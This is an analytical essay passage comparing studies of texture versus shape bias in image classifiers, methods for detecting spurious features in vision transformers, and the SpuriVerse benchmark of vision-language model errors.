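Only some photographs have watermarks, but every object has both a texture and a shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. For the cat image, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. People usually classified such images by shape. The researchers concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture.

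The same ResNet-50 design learned to use shape when trained on repainted images, so the bias toward texture was not a fixed property of the architecture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) reached a similar conclusion by changing the augmentation, the random alterations made to each image during training. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) report in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the 2020 study found that changing how images were blurred or cropped affected shape bias more than changing the architecture did.

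Wolff and Wolff changed only the test images. They masked the background and also shrank the object. Halving an object's width halves the length of its outline but reduces its textured area to a quarter.

The shape-bias score leaves out answers that match neither cue. Since Wolff and Wolff also report how many answers matched one of the two, one can work out the shares of all answers:

| Change to the test images | Shape bias | Match shape | Match texture | Match neither |
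|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Background masked | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| Masked, object at half size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| Masked, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

Masking the background made the network use shape far more often. Shrinking the object also raised the network's shape bias, but mainly because texture became unreadable sooner than shape did. At half size, most of the lost texture answers became answers that matched neither cue. At quarter size, shape bias was at its highest, but the network recognised shapes less often than before.

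Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues had also filled silhouettes of objects with texture, on a plain background, and still found a texture bias. Wolff and Wolff reply that silhouettes lack the edges inside an object, such as the line between a cat's leg and its body, whereas style transfer preserves them. Either way, a figure such as 21.4% depends on both the network and the images used to test it. The 87.7% is no closer to the network's true bias than the 21.4%, because there is no neutral amount of texture for a picture to have.

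### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues have two further objections to the images with conflicting cues. The repainted "textures" also contain colours and pieces of outline, so an answer that matches the texture may come from a local shape. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think of shape.

They instead suppressed one feature and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt its global shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shapes. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which blurs the picture but preserves strong edges, and suppressed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified versions of 800 pictures in 16 categories, with the people choosing from written names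 instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet, a convolutional network | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
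| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. However, the table cannot properly rank the features, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger blur would presumably have made texture look more important, but it would have damaged the shapes too. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, and the researchers concede that such artefacts may affect the results. They chose most of the pictures because a ResNet-50 classified them very confidently. Such pictures may contain more evidence than the network needs, so losing one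 feature would do less harm than usual.

Texture alone does not seem to be enough for the network. Shuffling the pieces of an image leaves the texture inside each piece intact, yet ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy with the 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. It kept 83% with the 3 × 3 grid, whose pieces are about 75 pixels wide. This suggests that the network relies on parts of objects larger than the smaller pieces, but not much on their overall arrangement. Style transfer can carry some local structure along with a texture, which would help to explain why the network's prediction matched the elephant's skin.

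Even so, the two papers' results conflict less than their titles do. Testing on pictures with conflicting cues is a swapped test, and testing on blurred pictures is close to a removed test. A network that uses both features but gives texture more weight can fail the first and pass the second, so it would look biased towards texture in one experiment and independent of texture in the other. Which description is useful depends on whether the network will be used on images with misleading textures or missing ones.

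Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on several kinds of images and found that shape mattered most for everyday photographs, while networks for medical images depended more on colour and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Fields and housing estates often have no characteristic outline, so texture may be the core feature in satellite and aerial images, in which case a shape bias would not make the network more correct.

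### Searching without a suspect

The experiments on watermarks and textures began with a feature that someone already suspected. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, search more broadly. A vision transformer of the kind they tested divides a picture into 196 patches, called tokens, and can process the picture with a token left out. This avoids the blacked-out patches that misled the networks in Jain and colleagues' experiments. Kang and colleagues remove each token in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. This fall, *z*ᵢ, is the token's influence. They then compare tokens outside the object's bounding box with those inside it:

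average index = (mean *z*ᵢ outside) / (mean *z*ᵢ inside)

maximum index = (largest *z*ᵢ outside) / (largest *z*ᵢ inside).

A maximum index above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box. The average index closely resembles a ratio that Lapuschkin and colleagues calculated from heat maps in 2019.

They applied this to three networks with the same architecture but different training. On ImageNet pictures that all three classified correctly, the maximum index averaged 0.64 for the network with ordinary training, 0.68 for MAE and 0.35 for DINO, which is pretrained without labels. Training therefore affected which parts of a picture the networks relied on. The search also found pictures in which the most influential tokens lay on a watermark.

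A high index does not prove that a feature is spurious. Space bars, pucks and ping-pong balls had the three highest scores in all three networks. The box for a space bar excludes the rest of the keyboard, even though a keyboard is reasonable evidence of a space bar. A tiny object also raises the maximum index because the largest of 190 values tends to exceed the largest of 6, even if position makes no difference. Kang and colleagues recognise that small objects and inconsistent boxes raise the scores. They also report that correctly classified pictures have lower scores, but this does not hold for the average index. After ordinary training, the average was 0.54 for these pictures and 0.51 for those that at least one network got wrong.

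The method can also miss features. If a watermark covers ten tokens, removing one leaves nine, and the prediction may hardly change. Removing one token matters even less when grass fills half the picture. "Carton" is not among the ten highest-scoring classes for any of the three networks, as expected, since the validation pictures of cartons have no watermark to remove. Showing that a network would respond to the watermark requires adding it, as Li and colleagues did.

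Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their scores against known spurious features, which are rarely available on this scale. Planted features could provide that check. A researcher could train transformers on photographs, with watermarks added to a known share of one class, then measure how much the models rely on the watermarks by adding and removing them, and see whether the index rises with that reliance.

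### Starting from a model's mistakes

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious features by starting from wrong answers. They studied vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. An umbrella, for example, may lead such a model to say that it is raining when the picture shows sunshine. The researchers built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, in several steps:

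1. They collected 11,225 multiple-choice questions that the model GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of 55,911.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious features, and human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each of the 194, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer.
4. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature than without it.

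This left 124 types of spurious correlation. The third step resembles a planted-feature experiment on a finished model, but it uses only ten pictures per version. A model that is right half the time with or without the feature would pass the 30-point threshold by chance about 13% of the time. With three such models, if they are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 35%. Of the 194 questions, 124 (64%) passed, so chance cannot account for most of the set, though some questions may have passed by chance.

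Qwen-2.5-7b was the most accurate of the 15 models tested on the 124 original questions, but its score of 35.0% was below the 40.7% expected from guessing. It scored 77.9% on other questions from the same sources. A score below chance would be expected if the spurious feature points to a wrong answer, as in a swapped test. The score also reflects the researchers' choice of questions, all of which GPT-4o had already got wrong. This helps explain GPT-4o's score of 17.3%, and other models probably share some of its weaknesses. On the generated pictures with the feature, the best model, o4-mini, scored 50.5%.

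Small differences between models are unreliable here too. Llama-3.2-11b scored 37.9% in the preprint of *Escaping the SpuriVerse* and 25.3% in the final version. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Instructions helped somewhat. When Yang, Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features first and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning helped more. They trained Qwen-2.5-7b on some types of spurious correlation and tested it on others:

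| Fine-tuning data for Qwen-2.5-7b | Unseen spurious correlations | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original questions with spurious features | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with spurious features | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The rise to 78.4% suggests that a model can learn to resist spurious features that were absent from its fine-tuning data. Yang, Lee and colleagues think that it learned to attend to the whole scene, but a model that had only become better at judging scenes should not lose 14 points on ordinary questions. Another explanation is that it learned to avoid the answer suggested by the most prominent thing in the picture, since that answer was wrong throughout the fine-tuning data. This rule would work on new spurious features but fail on ordinary pictures, where the most prominent thing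 usually suggests the right answer. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of the loss but lowered the score on questions with spurious features by 13.6 points, which fits this explanation. The test set of unseen correlations contained only about 25 original questions, so each was worth about 4 points.

### How well planted features predict natural ones

Experiments with planted features predict fairly well which natural features a classifier will learn. The copyright tag appeared on only a fifth of the horse pictures, but it was easy to detect and distinctive of horses. In Bacha and George's experiments, a coloured square on some of the dog pictures soon made a network classify ships with the square as dogs. The tag on the sports car and the watermark on ImageNet's other classes had a similar effect. Wolff and Wolff found that networks rely on features with more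 pixels, both in simple generated shapes and in repainted photographs.

Experiments in which every training image carried the planted feature are a poor guide to the size of the effect in networks trained on ordinary photographs. Malhotra and colleagues' networks got every image wrong when a fixed pixel pointed to another class. ResNet-50 still correctly classified almost half of the watermarked ImageNet pictures and nearly half of the cartons without a watermark. It had learned the objects because, for many pictures, it had no other way to reduce its loss. The natural watermarks are therefore closer to the rare patterns of Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri than to the features planted in shiftMNIST.

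Planted features also have no meaning outside the experiment. Many natural features are useful evidence, as an umbrella is evidence of rain, so it is harder to say how much reliance on them is a mistake.

Planting a feature also does not reveal which spurious features a real dataset already contains, and every method of searching for them misses some. A search that starts from errors, like SpuriVerse, would probably have missed the tag on the horses, because the tag produced correct answers. Heat maps could not separate the characters on the cartons from the cartons. They also cannot pinpoint a feature spread evenly over the whole picture, like the shift in brightness that Malhotra and colleagues planted.
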